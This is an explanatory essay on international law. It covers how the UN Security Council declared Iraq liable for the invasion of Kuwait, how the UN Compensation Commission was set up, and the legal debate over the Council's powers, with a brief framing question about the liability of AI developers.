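# Security Council findings of liability as the basis of mass-claims bodies, and the problem of an AI catastrophe

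## Claims bodies, state responsibility and the Security Council

A mass-claims body is an institution that decides very many compensation claims arising from one event or conflict. The main example is the United Nations Compensation Commission, which the UN Security Council created in 1991 to handle claims for losses from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. Before anyone had filed a claim, the Council declared Iraq legally liable to compensate for those losses. A catastrophe involving artificial intelligence could also cause losses to very many people. But its cause might be disputed, or several developers might have contributed to it, and it is much less clear that anyone could then make a comparable declaration.

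The declaration mattered because a claimant must normally prove that the respondent did something wrongful and that the wrong caused the loss, and the respondent may contest both. A court can hear that argument in full for a handful of claimants, but not for millions. Nineteen panels of experts reviewed the claims against Iraq. If each panel had sat for 2,000 hours a year and spent one hour on each claim, the work would have taken about seventy years, but the panels finished in 2005. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, reported that the number of small individual claims and Iraq's acceptance of legal responsibility made a detailed review of each one "neither warranted nor feasible". The Governing Council set the Commission's policy, and its members were the states then sitting on the Security Council.

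Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims with the United Nations Compensation Commission, seeking $352.5 billion. The Commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants and made the last payment in January 2022. The Security Council ended the Commission's mandate in February 2022 with Resolution 2621 (United Nations Compensation Commission, *Security Council Resolutions*), and the office closed at the end of that year.

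### From conduct to amount

The usual guide to a claim against a state is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (2007), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted in 2001 and published with commentaries. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often cite them. A dispute between the United Kingdom and Albania illustrates how they work. On 22 October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Strait, and members of their crews died. The United Kingdom blamed Albania, and the dispute went first to the Security Council and then to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court.

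A claim starts with conduct, which can be an act or a failure to act. According to the International Law Commission, states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over acts. Albania's conduct was an omission. The Court never identified who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned nobody.

The conduct must then be attributable to the state, meaning that it counts as the state's own. The acts of any state organ count, from a parliament down to a mayor or a police officer. The acts of private people and companies generally do not, unless they were working on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Attribution first requires identifying who or what caused the event. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required a claimant "to identify with reasonable certainty the actors and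 their association with the State".

A state may still have to answer for harm done by private people if it failed to take steps it owed to others. When militant students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy, although the seizure itself was not at first Iran's act. Due diligence is the legal term for a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to others from activities under its jurisdiction.

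Conduct attributed to a state is unlawful only if it also breaches an international obligation that bound the state at the time. The state cannot rely on its own law as a defence. There is no general requirement of an intention to harm. Some obligations require the claimant to prove knowledge or carelessness and others do not, and the International Law Commission laid down no presumption either way.

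The breach must also have caused the loss in fact, and the loss must not be too remote from the breach. Tribunals have described the remoteness test in terms such as directness, foreseeability and proximity, and the International Law Commission declined to choose between them. The Council chose "direct" loss for Iraq. A second cause does not normally reduce what the responsible state owes, which is why Albania had to pay in full for damage from mines it had not laid.

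The claimant must also have suffered an injury, either material damage, such as a wrecked ship, or moral damage, such as pain or the death of a relative. A state can break an obligation without injuring anyone, for example by failing to pass a law that a treaty calls for, but compensation requires a loss.

The last question is how much the responsible state owes. It must make full reparation, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, explained in the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928 as wiping out the consequences of the illegal act as far as possible. The state must first restore the earlier situation where that is feasible, then pay for the remaining loss, including any lost profits the claimant can establish. A claimant cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided.

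The articles apply only to states and only to wrongful conduct. Most AI developers are private companies, so they cannot be respondents under the articles. A duty to pay for harm from a lawful activity has to come from another rule.

### Liability and amount

Liability, meaning the duty to compensate, depends on conduct, attribution and breach, while the amount depends on the size of each loss. The International Law Commission points out that the Statute of the International Court of Justice separates disputes over a fact that would amount to a breach from disputes over the nature or extent of reparation. Causation is relevant to both liability and amount. Whether the breach did any harm at all is a question of liability, while whether it caused a particular claimant's loss is part of working out the award.

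In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled on responsibility and compensation eight months apart. According to its *Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of Amount of Compensation)* (1949), the Court held Albania responsible on 9 April 1949 for the explosions, the damage and the deaths, but lacked some of the information it needed to fix a sum. Albania then argued that the parties had asked the Court to decide only whether Albania owed compensation, not how much. The Court assessed the amount anyway. Experts it appointed found the British figures for the ships reasonable, and it accepted documents as proof of the claim for the sailors. The total was £843,947, according to the Court's *Corfu Channel (United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v. Albania)* (1949).

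Splitting the case this way is merely convenient when there is one claimant, but it is necessary when there are millions, because the questions about the respondent's conduct have the same answer for everybody. A shopkeeper in Kuwait who lost stock to looters and a foreign worker who fled the country suffered very different losses, but both could rely on the same answer about whether Iraq had invaded unlawfully. An institution that can take the shared answer as given still has to decide the individual part of each claim, which is a large task. Although Iraq's liability was settled before the Commission opened, claimants recovered only about 15 per cent of what they had asked for, which Gaffey attributed to the thoroughness of the review.

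A finding of liability is an authoritative statement that a named party must compensate. A court can make one, states can write one into a treaty, and the Security Council, a political body, made one in 1991. In the International Law Commission's view, the obligation to make reparation arises automatically when a state commits the wrong, whether or not any other state has protested, so the finding does not create the duty. Its practical value is that the respondent can no longer reopen the question of liability in each claim.

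### The Council's powers and its votes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. According to the United Nations, the Council had eleven members until 31 August 1965, and a decision needed seven votes instead of the current nine.

Most of the Council's powers over disputes come from two chapters of the UN Charter. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them peacefully, which the parties are generally free to reject. Under Chapter VII, once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39), it can impose measures such as sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's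 decisions.

None of these articles mentions compensation, but Gaffey nonetheless traced the Commission's authority to Chapter VII. The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not settle whether this was a proper use of Chapter VII. The International Law Commission accepted that an international organisation may need to take a position on whether a state has broken the law, but left the consequences to the organisation's own constitution. It also left action under the Charter outside the scope of the articles.

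Article 27 of the Charter sets the voting rules. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All others need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto, since its vote against a proposal defeats it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a proposal, although the literal wording might suggest that it does. The Council has long followed this practice, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. According to the companion website to the handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the point came up again in 2020, when Resolution 2504 passed with France as the only permanent member in favour.

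The Corfu dispute is an early example of the Council trying to settle blame by vote. The British delegation first asked it to find that Albania had laid the minefield or connived at it. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and twenty-second meeting* (1947), the British delegate admitted that he had no eyewitnesses and no complete proof. France's delegate doubted that Albania had the mines or the equipment to lay them, but he said that troops guarded that coast and that the mines were too close to the shore for the authorities to have missed them. The final draft therefore contained only the narrower finding that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian authorities' knowledge. Syria and Poland had objected that an accuser must prove the case completely. The British delegate replied that, under that standard, his country could never hang a murderer without an eyewitness to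 the crime.

The draft received seven votes on 25 March 1947, then enough to pass, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Poland also voted against, and Syria abstained. On 9 April the Council instead adopted a resolution recommending that the two governments take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The Court's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1948) contains the resolution's text. The Court's eventual finding, two years after the vote, also rested on what Albania must have known, but it came from judges rather than from delegates who could bargain over the wording.

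### When a party to the dispute must abstain

The United Kingdom did not vote on its own complaint. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists this on its *S/PV.122* page as an abstention under Article 27(3). That paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain in decisions under Chapter VI and under Article 52(3), which concerns settlement through regional arrangements. The aim is that no member should be "party, judge and jury at the same time", a phrase from a Council debate quoted in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014). The duty applies to both permanent and elected members, but not to states friendly with a party. Albania was not a UN member in 1947 and had no vote, but the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the dispute, was free to veto the draft.

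Even in the narrow set of cases where the rule applies, it has little force when nobody insists on it. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, read the draft as falling within Chapter VI because it urged the parties to resolve the dispute peacefully, but they note that no member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Ukraine complained in the Council in 2016 that members continued to ignore the rule "blatantly". Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, links the rule's recent importance mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

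The rule would not help secure a binding finding of liability even if every member respected it, because it does not apply to Chapter VII. A permanent member could veto a Chapter VII resolution that declared it liable. Iraq had no seat on the Council in 1991, and no permanent member cast a veto on its behalf.

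## How the Council declared Iraq liable

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council condemned the invasion the same day in Resolution 660. In October 1990 the Council reminded Iraq that it was liable for the losses caused by the invasion. In March 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out, the Council demanded that Iraq accept its liability. In April it reaffirmed the liability and decided to set up a compensation fund and a commission, and in May it created both.

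### A reminder and a demand

The UN Security Council first raised compensation as a minor item in *Resolution 674 (1990)*, of 29 October 1990, which dealt mostly with foreign hostages, food and water for people in Kuwait, and the treatment of embassies. The Council reminded Iraq that it was liable under international law for any loss, damage or injury to Kuwait, to other states and to their nationals and companies. It also invited states to collect information about their claims, for use in any lawful arrangements that might be set up later. The resolution passed by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions.

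When the Council adopted Resolution 674, Iraq still occupied Kuwait and no body existed to receive claims. Graefrath (1995), in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*, reads the resolution as confirming a duty that already existed, and rejects the view that the Compensation Commission's jurisdiction came from it. Graefrath was a former member of the International Law Commission and a severe critic of the whole compensation scheme, but this point does not depend on that criticism, since the resolution contains nothing about jurisdiction. Its practical use was to give governments several months' notice to gather evidence.

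In November the Council authorised the states cooperating with Kuwait to use force after 15 January 1991 (Resolution 678), and the fighting began on 16 January. On 27 February Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the Council agreeing to comply fully with all twelve of its resolutions on the invasion, including Resolution 674.

The United States then drafted Resolution 686, which set out what Iraq had to do before the hostilities could end for good. Paragraph 2(b) demanded that Iraq "accept in principle its liability" for the losses. According to the *Report of the Security Council* (1993), which covers the year to June 1991, the US delegate added the words "under international law" orally at the meeting. With those words, Iraq would be acknowledging a legal duty and not just agreeing to pay. Cuba proposed eighteen amendments, and the Council adopted none. One, which got two votes, would have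 replaced the demand with a note that Iraq had committed itself to these steps. The Council adopted the resolution on 2 March by eleven votes to one, with Cuba against and China, India and Yemen abstaining.

The coalition kept its authority to use force until Iraq complied. The next day, Iraq told the UN that it had agreed to fulfil its obligations under the resolution, though in Graefrath's view it "had no choice".

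### The wording of Resolution 687

A month later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* (1991) set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Many of its thirty-four paragraphs deal with the border, Iraq's weapons and sanctions. Paragraph 16 declares Iraq liable, in wording that differs from that of the two earlier resolutions.

| | Resolution 674 | Resolution 686 | Resolution 687, paragraph 16 |
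|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 October 1990 | 2 March 1991 | 3 April 1991 |
| What the Council did | Reminded Iraq that it was liable | Demanded that Iraq accept its liability in principle | Reaffirmed that Iraq was liable |
| Losses covered | "any loss, damage or injury" | The same | "any direct loss, damage" or injury, including environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources |
| Who suffered them | Kuwait, third states, and their nationals and corporations | The same | Foreign governments, nationals and corporations |
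| Iraq's conduct | Invasion and "illegal occupation" | The same | "unlawful invasion and occupation" |
| Iraq's earlier debts | No mention | No mention | Left to "the normal mechanisms" |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 13, 0, 2 | 11, 1, 3 | 12, 1, 2 |

The word "direct" narrowed the liability. Graefrath thought the drafters wanted to exclude claims without a close enough causal link to the war. The resolution does not define the word, so the Commission had to work out what it meant.

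Because the Council had mentioned the environment, a government claiming for a polluted coast did not first have to show that such harm counted as damage. Graefrath considered the reference to the environment new and traced the phrase about natural resources to UN General Assembly resolutions on the territories under Israeli occupation. The Assembly had affirmed in them a right to full compensation for depleted resources, but the Council had never acted to enforce it.

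The declaration did not cover debts that Iraq owed before 2 August 1990, so a bank with an unpaid loan from the 1980s had to pursue Iraq elsewhere. The Council did protect such lenders in paragraph 17, which declared void any statement Iraq had made since the invasion repudiating its foreign debt.

The adjectives also changed slightly. In the two earlier texts, only the occupation was "illegal", while in paragraph 16 "unlawful" comes before "invasion" and covers both the invasion and the occupation.

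In paragraph 18 the Council decided to create a fund to pay the claims and a commission to administer it. In paragraph 19 it gave the Secretary-General thirty days to propose how the fund and commission would work. The proposals had to cover Iraq's contribution, as a percentage of its oil exports, taking into account the needs of its people and its capacity to pay. They also had to include procedures for valuing losses, verifying claims and resolving disputes.

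Twelve members voted for Resolution 687, including all five permanent members. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. China, which had abstained in March, now voted in favour.

The Secretary-General reported on 2 May, and on 20 May the UN Security Council's *Resolution 692 (1991)* established the fund and the Commission. Fourteen members voted in favour, including Yemen, and Cuba abstained. The resolution made Iraq's oil exports after 3 April subject to the contribution. In it, the Security Council also threatened to keep or reimpose the ban on Iraqi oil if Iraq failed to carry out the Governing Council's decisions. In the preamble the Security Council described Resolutions 674, 686 and 687 together as concerning Iraq's liability for "direct" loss, although the word had appeared only in Resolution 687.

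### Iraq's acceptance and its protest

Under paragraph 33 of Resolution 687, the formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted the terms, which it did on 6 April. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 6, 1991* (1991), part of a chronology compiled from press reports, reports that the speaker of Iraq's National Assembly called the resolution unjust but said "there was no other choice".

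The foreign minister wrote much the same in Iraq's official letter of acceptance, issued in the UN's Spanish version as *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991). After several pages of objections, the letter ends with the minister stating that Iraq has no alternative but to accept. The minister complained that the Council had held Iraq responsible for environmental damage without anyone having established that responsibility. The minister also objected that Iraq had no matching right to compensation for its own losses, although, by the minister's account, more than 88,000 tonnes of explosives had fallen on the country. Other parties, the minister wrote, could even claim for losses caused by their own failure to honour commitments to Iraq after the embargo began. Another objection was that Iraq's role in the coming consultations was unclear.

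The letter's omissions are useful evidence. The minister objected that the terms were vindictive and one-sided, but did not deny that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, which the letter calls the events of 2 August 1990. The minister disputed Iraq's liability only in the passage on the environment.

Iraq had little room to refuse. Foreign troops held part of its territory, and the Council's embargo of August 1990 was still in force. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end only after the Council had approved the compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Graefrath points out that any permanent member, which could have vetoed the embargo in 1990, could after April 1991 veto its removal. A government in that position would probably have accepted much harsher terms, so the letter is poor evidence of what Iraq thought it owed, and lawyers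 disagree about its legal weight.

Iraq protested on 27 May 1991, a week after the Council created the Commission. In the protest, as Graefrath quotes it, Iraq objected to provisions that it said endangered "all concepts of justice and equity" and described the Commission as both its adversary and its arbitrator. The Secretary-General had proposed that the Commission inform Iraq of every claim and let it comment. But the Council had adopted only the part of his report on the institutions, and had told the Governing Council merely to take the rest into account. Two years later, when the dispute was mostly about procedure and money, Iraq was still complaining that the reports it received did not even contain the claimants' names.

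Despite its acceptance, Iraq did not cooperate over payment either. It declined to export oil on the Council's conditions, so in October 1992 the Council ordered states holding the proceeds of earlier Iraqi oil sales to hand them over. The compensation fund was to receive 30 per cent of the money.

### Earlier calls for compensation

The Council had previously told states to pay for military attacks. In Resolution 290 of December 1970, it condemned Portugal for invading Guinea and demanded full compensation for the damage to life and property. In Resolution 387 of March 1976, it called on South Africa to meet Angola's "just claims" for full compensation and to restore the equipment its forces had seized. In Resolution 527 of December 1982, it demanded that South Africa pay Lesotho full compensation for an attack there. Graefrath, who collected these cases, also lists resolutions on an Israeli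 raid on Beirut airport in 1968 and on Southern Rhodesia's attacks on Zambia in 1979.

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear installation, and in Resolution 487 the Council unanimously considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". The resolution notes that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for the attack. Ten years later, Iraq's foreign minister complained in the letter of acceptance that the Council had never enforced that resolution, yet was now imposing severe terms on Iraq. The comparison is fair, though in 1981 there was no body to turn the Council's statement into an award.

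None of the other resolutions came with a claims procedure. Resolution 290 came closest, because in it the Council asked the Secretary-General to help Guinea assess the damage. The Council did not examine individual claims, fix an amount or decide how anyone should pay.

Some members thought even a general call for compensation went too far. During the debate on Angola in 1976, the British delegate said the Council "is not a court of law" and that legal disputes should normally go to the International Court of Justice. The French delegate agreed. Pakistan's delegate replied that the Council had not set the amount of compensation or the manner of payment, which was a court's job. It had only noted that South African forces had entered Angola and occupied it for a time, and "that fact alone called for compensation".

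When the United Kingdom and France sponsored Resolution 687 in 1991, Yemen and Cuba agreed that Iraq was liable but objected to the Council's role in settling the claims. Yemen's delegate accepted Iraq's responsibility under international law but opposed having the Council specify how it should pay, and asked for a neutral party to decide the claims. Cuba's delegate said that Kuwait could legitimately expect full compensation, but that nothing in the Charter allowed the Council to determine such claims. The British delegate answered that the Council should remember the need for compensation but not cripple Iraq's economy. Graefrath notes that this did not address the objection.

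### What was new in 1991

Telling an aggressor that it owed compensation was therefore an established practice, but the legal force behind it was new in Iraq's case. Graefrath quotes the international lawyer Vera Gowlland-Debbas, who found that the Council had called for compensation in the past but had not linked this to decisions under Chapter VII or involved itself in the amount. In 1991 it linked compensation to a Chapter VII decision and involved itself in the amount through the Commission.

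The range of claimants was also much wider. The Council had called on Portugal to compensate Guinea and on South Africa to compensate Angola or Lesotho, so each call concerned one injured state. Paragraph 16 covered losses to any foreign government, person or company. It therefore applied directly to a migrant worker who had fled Kuwait, or a firm with a ruined warehouse there.

After the First World War, the victors set up a Reparation Commission under the Treaty of Versailles to settle what Germany owed. In 1991 the Council created a claims body by its own resolution rather than by a peace treaty, gave it an income from Iraqi oil and backed it with the threat of an embargo.

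Under paragraph 18, the fund exists to pay "claims that fall within paragraph 16", the paragraph that declares Iraq liable. Paragraph 16 therefore also defined the Commission's task, which was to decide whether each loss fell within it.

### The conditions that made it possible

Six conditions helped the Council to make this declaration:

- Iraq was the only state whose liability was in question.
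- It had invaded openly, with its own army, and had announced that it was annexing Kuwait.
- Nobody disputed who had done it, including Iraq.
- The Council had already found a breach in Resolution 660.
- No permanent member opposed the declaration.
- Iraq had lost the war by the time the Council created the claims body.

In the Corfu Channel dispute of 1947, the delegates had argued over who laid the mines and what Albania knew. In 1990 it was clear that Iraq's army had invaded Kuwait, and because an army is an organ of the state, the invasion was attributable to Iraq. In Resolution 660 the Council found a breach of the peace, which is not the same as finding that a state has broken a legal obligation. But the two are hard to separate in the case of an invasion, and by October the Council was calling the occupation illegal.

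Agreement among the permanent members was less certain. The Soviet Union had vetoed the draft against Albania in 1947, but it co-sponsored Resolutions 686 and 692. As far as the recorded positions show, no permanent member voted against any of the four resolutions on liability in 1990 and 1991, and only China abstained, on Resolution 686. This unity took some bargaining. Graefrath cites the lawyer Michael Reisman's remark that the United States secured the authorisation of force in November 1990 partly through side deals with the Soviet Union and China.

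Iraq's military defeat seems to have mattered more for creating a claims body than for declaring Iraq liable. The Council first declared Iraq liable in October 1990, before the coalition began its campaign. Portugal, South Africa and Israel had also carried out attacks that the Council could easily attribute to them, and no veto stopped the resolutions against them. But they had not lost a war, and none of them ever faced a claims body. A single successful case cannot prove which condition was indispensable, but defeat did allow the Council to make compensation a term of the ceasefire. Iraq's oil mattered as well, because a defeated state with nothing to export could have been just as liable and paid almost nothing.

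## The dispute over the Council's power to declare liability

Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter allowed the Council to treat Iraq as it did. The debate often runs together three things that the Council did under Chapter VII:

- It found a breach of the peace, in Resolution 660.
- It affirmed that Iraq had a duty to compensate, in Resolutions 674, 686 and 687.
- It created the Commission to decide individual claims, in Resolution 692.

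An argument can be convincing against the Commission but fail against the Council's statement that Iraq was liable. Graefrath spent most of an article attacking the Commission, yet concluded that the Council's competence to affirm Iraq's duty "does not raise any question".

### Finding a breach of the peace

Article 39 of the Charter expressly gives the Council the power to determine whether there is a threat to the peace or a breach of it. Graefrath, who reads Chapter VII narrowly, agrees that the Council has this power and wide discretion in using it. Article 24 limits that discretion by requiring the Council to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations. But Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait was an obvious breach of the peace, and neither Yemen nor Cuba disputed that finding when they objected to Resolution 687.

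A finding under Article 39 does not establish who owes compensation. The article covers threats to the peace, which need not involve any wrongdoing. In Resolution 2177 of 2014, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, but it held no state liable for the disease.

### Affirming a duty to compensate

Some lawyers deny that the Council may declare a state legally responsible. Graefrath quotes several members of the International Law Commission on this point. Mohamed Bennouna argued that the Council is a political body that does not apply the law, and that it acts beyond its powers (*ultra vires*) when it decides on a state's responsibility. Christian Tomuschat favoured a broad reading of Chapter VII, but thought that the Council had the functions of a police force and never those of a court. In 1993 Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then in charge of the Commission's work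 on state responsibility, took a similar view, except that he thought the Council could determine that an act of aggression had occurred and attribute it to a state.

That exception nearly covers Iraq. In Resolution 660 the Council found a breach of the peace rather than aggression, but it named Iraq's forces as the invaders. An unlawful invasion automatically creates a duty to compensate, so the Council adds no new burden by mentioning that duty. Arangio-Ruiz nonetheless doubted that the Charter could easily justify the part of Resolution 687 that made Iraq pay for war damage and set out how to assess it.

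In the 1976 debate on Angola, the United Kingdom and France took a position close to Bennouna's, objecting that the Council was not a court. The British delegate relied on Article 36 of the Charter, which favours sending legal disputes to the International Court of Justice. The delegate accepted that the damage might well be extensive and that Angola might have grounds for a claim, but thought the Council was the wrong place to consider it. The French delegate added that the Council did not seem qualified to judge whether claims for damages were well founded.

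The resolution on Angola did not ask the Council to judge any claim, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out. Graefrath accuses the British and French delegates of confusing a general duty to compensate with decisions on particular claims, so that any mention of compensation would seem improper.

Fifteen years later both countries sponsored Resolution 687, which went much further. In an explanation recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1991), the French delegate said it was only fair that reparations should cover losses such as the damage to Kuwait's oil industry, and did not mention the International Court of Justice.

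The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Article 36 belongs to Chapter VI, while the Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII. But if the Council is unfit to judge claims because it is not a court, it is unfit under either chapter, and the objection applies more strongly to a claims body than to one sentence about Angola. Both countries had fought in the coalition against Iraq, which may explain their change of position better than any legal distinction.

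None of the states that declined to support the 1991 resolution objected to its statement that Iraq was liable. Yemen and Cuba accepted the statement, though Cuba's delegate complained that the sponsors had rejected an amendment from the non-aligned countries and that foreign companies, as well as Kuwait, would benefit. Ecuador abstained only because of the paragraphs on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. Its delegate argued that Chapter VII cannot give the Council more powers than the Charter contains, but did not apply this argument to compensation.

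The main judicial support for a broad power is the International Court of Justice's *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971), the advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had administered the territory since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal in Resolution 276 of 1970. The Council then asked the Court what this meant for other states.

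The Court advised that Article 24 gives the Council general powers to match its responsibility for peace, in addition to the specific powers in other chapters. It also advised that Article 25 can make the Council's decisions binding outside Chapter VII, depending on the wording and circumstances of each resolution. In the Court's view, a binding determination that a situation is illegal must have consequences. It concluded that South Africa had to leave Namibia and that other UN members had to treat its presence there as illegal.

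If the Council can bindingly declare one occupation illegal without invoking Chapter VII, it can presumably do so for another under Chapter VII and state the usual consequence, a duty to compensate. The opinion supports the Commission much less, because the Court was not dealing with a body that decided monetary claims. Graefrath also notes that lawyers did not generally accept the Court's broad reading of the Council's powers.

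Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer and one of the judges in the minority, argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1971) that the Council cannot use peacekeeping as a pretext for exercising a different kind of power. He wrote that even when the Council is genuinely restoring peace, it cannot permanently change territorial rights. He thought such limits were necessary because it is easy to present any acutely controversial situation as a latent threat to peace.

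Fitzmaurice's objection is weak when the Council only affirms an existing duty, since that changes nobody's rights. It is stronger against a claims body whose awards permanently fix what a state owes, though he was writing about territory, not money.

The Court treated it as self-evident that apartheid harmed the people of Namibia, and refused South Africa's request to present further evidence. Fitzmaurice thought that finding a breach without an adequate investigation put the Court's own authority at risk. The apartheid laws were a matter of public record, and the invasion of Kuwait was equally plain, so the Court and the Council each ran little risk of getting the facts wrong. A finding made without an adequate investigation would be much harder to defend if the respondent denied having caused the harm.

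### Deciding individual claims

Supporters of the Commission can point to the broad wording of Chapter VII of the Charter. Article 41 lists measures such as cutting trade and communications, but Graefrath concedes that the list is not exhaustive. He quotes the American lawyer Oscar Schachter, who thought that the aim of restoring peace "appeared to leave room for almost any action" reasonably related to continued peace and security in the Gulf.

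Compensation fits this reading fairly well. A state that has lost its oil industry to an invasion and cannot get compensation has a reason to keep the conflict going. Kuwait's delegate told the UN Security Council that it was inconceivable for Iraq to return to its former situation without paying for what it had done. Zaire's delegate argued that an extraordinary crisis required extraordinary solutions, and trusted the Secretary-General's guidance to keep the machinery impartial.

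Graefrath argues that a reading this broad would turn the Council into a world government restrained only by the veto. Limiting the Council to recommendations under Chapter VI would be pointless, in his view, if it could impose a settlement under Chapter VII whenever this might help to keep the peace. He concludes that Chapter VII lets the Council stop the fighting so that the states concerned can settle their dispute, but not settle it for them.

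The lawyer D. W. Greig, whom Graefrath quotes, argued that a measure under Chapter VII must relate directly to restoring peace, not just have peace as its ultimate object. An order to withdraw troops easily meets this test, but valuing the stock that a shopkeeper lost to looters is much harder to justify. By the time the Council created the Commission, the fighting was over and Kuwait had its government back. In Graefrath's view, the Council was then simply enforcing the payment of debts, which the Charter gives it no power to do.

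He concludes that the Commission's awards bound neither Iraq nor anyone else, because a subsidiary body cannot have more power than the body that created it. In his view, other states also remained free to negotiate lump-sum settlements directly with Iraq.

In *The Impact of Security Council Decisions on Dispute Settlement Procedures* (1994), the British lawyer Derek Bowett argued that a Council decision that violates the Charter does not bind anyone. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and Bowett read these words as a limit. He doubted that states had ever meant to give the Council unlimited power to change their legal rights. The article is mainly about disputes over countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that one state takes in response to another's wrong, so it supports Graefrath's conclusion only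 if the Commission exceeded the Charter.

Yemen and Cuba wanted the International Court of Justice to deal with reparations. Yemen's delegate read out the part of the Court's Statute that covers "the nature or extent of the reparation". Cuba's delegate observed that the longest resolution the Council had ever considered did not mention the Court, and argued that the Council could not take over the functions of another UN organ.

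This alternative had a serious weakness. Under the passage that Yemen's delegate read out, the Court has jurisdiction only if the states involved consent, so Iraq would have had to agree. A foreign worker who had fled Kuwait would also have needed a government willing to sue, because only states can bring cases there. Yemen's request for a neutral party was more practical, since states could have met it by setting up an independent tribunal.

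Hazel Fox, a British lawyer, took a middle position. According to Graefrath, she thought that Chapter VII might cover the creation of the Commission and the fund, but that decisions on the claims themselves fell under Chapter VI and required a separate body or procedure.

In 1995, after Graefrath's article appeared, the appeals judges of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council had also created under Chapter VII, rejected an argument much like the one about subsidiary bodies. They held that the Council did not need judicial powers of its own to set up a court as a means of restoring peace. The decision helps the Commission's defenders but does not settle the matter, because the judges were ruling on the legality of their own tribunal, and on criminal trials rather than compensation.

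No other institution has clear authority to settle the dispute. The International Court of Justice said in the Namibia opinion that it had no general power to review the decisions of other UN organs. The Institut de droit international (2017), an association of international lawyers, noted in preparatory work for its Tokyo session that the Council's decisions must respect the rule of law. It found nothing in the UN declaration on the rule of law about how to put this limit into effect, and considered judicial control as one possibility.

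By the time Graefrath wrote, about 30 states had taken part in the Commission's work and about 80 had submitted claims. He dismissed these as political facts that could not replace a missing legal mandate. That may be right in principle, but a state that files claims with a body and accepts its payments is in a poor position to deny the body's authority afterwards. Although the argument from Chapter VI is still serious, it has had very little practical effect.

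### Whether Iraq's acceptance fills the gap

Iraq's consent might justify the Commission even if Chapter VII does not. The Secretary-General seemed to rely on consent in his May 1991 report, which found the legal basis for Iraq's payments in paragraph 19 of Resolution 687 and added that Iraq had officially accepted the resolution. Fox thought consent remained a valid basis for the procedure. The Belgian lawyer Pierre d'Argent saw the Council's demand that Iraq accept the resolution as a precaution, because it made Iraq agree to the use of powers it might otherwise have contested.

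Graefrath replies that Iraq accepted a duty to compensate, not a procedure that had yet to be designed. This is only partly right, because Resolution 687 already contained the decision to create a fund and a commission, so Iraq knew in April 1991 that it was accepting both. But it could not know the rules of procedure, which the Governing Council adopted in June 1992 and which gave Iraq very little part in the proceedings. Fox argued that a state that consents to a claims process is entitled at least to present its own view of the law and the facts.

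It is also doubtful whether a state in Iraq's position could consent at all. The closest legal guide is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although Iraq's letter of acceptance was not a treaty. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Treaties procured by lawful force are not void under this rule, since otherwise a defeated aggressor could never make a valid peace treaty. Article 75 also preserves an aggressor's obligations arising from measures that conform to the Charter.

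Iraq's acceptance of the compensation terms under threat of force could not give the Council a power it lacked. The pressure on Iraq to accept a ceasefire was probably lawful, because the Council had authorised the coalition to use force. But if the Charter did not allow the Council to impose the compensation terms, the Council had no right to keep up the threat of force until Iraq agreed to them, and the agreement has little value. If the Charter did allow it, Article 25 already obliged Iraq to comply, and the Council did not need Iraq's agreement.

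Other lawyers doubted any real agreement existed. Vera Gowlland-Debbas, as Graefrath quotes her, considered Resolution 687 undeniably unilateral because the Council could amend or revoke it at its own discretion. Eckart Klein likewise described its terms as conditions the Council had imposed on the aggressor.

Consent also binds only the state that gives it. When the Council ordered other countries to hand over the proceeds of Iraqi oil sales in October 1992, Iraq's letter could not oblige those countries to comply. China abstained on that resolution and said that seizing a country's frozen assets abroad raised complicated legal questions about that country's sovereignty.

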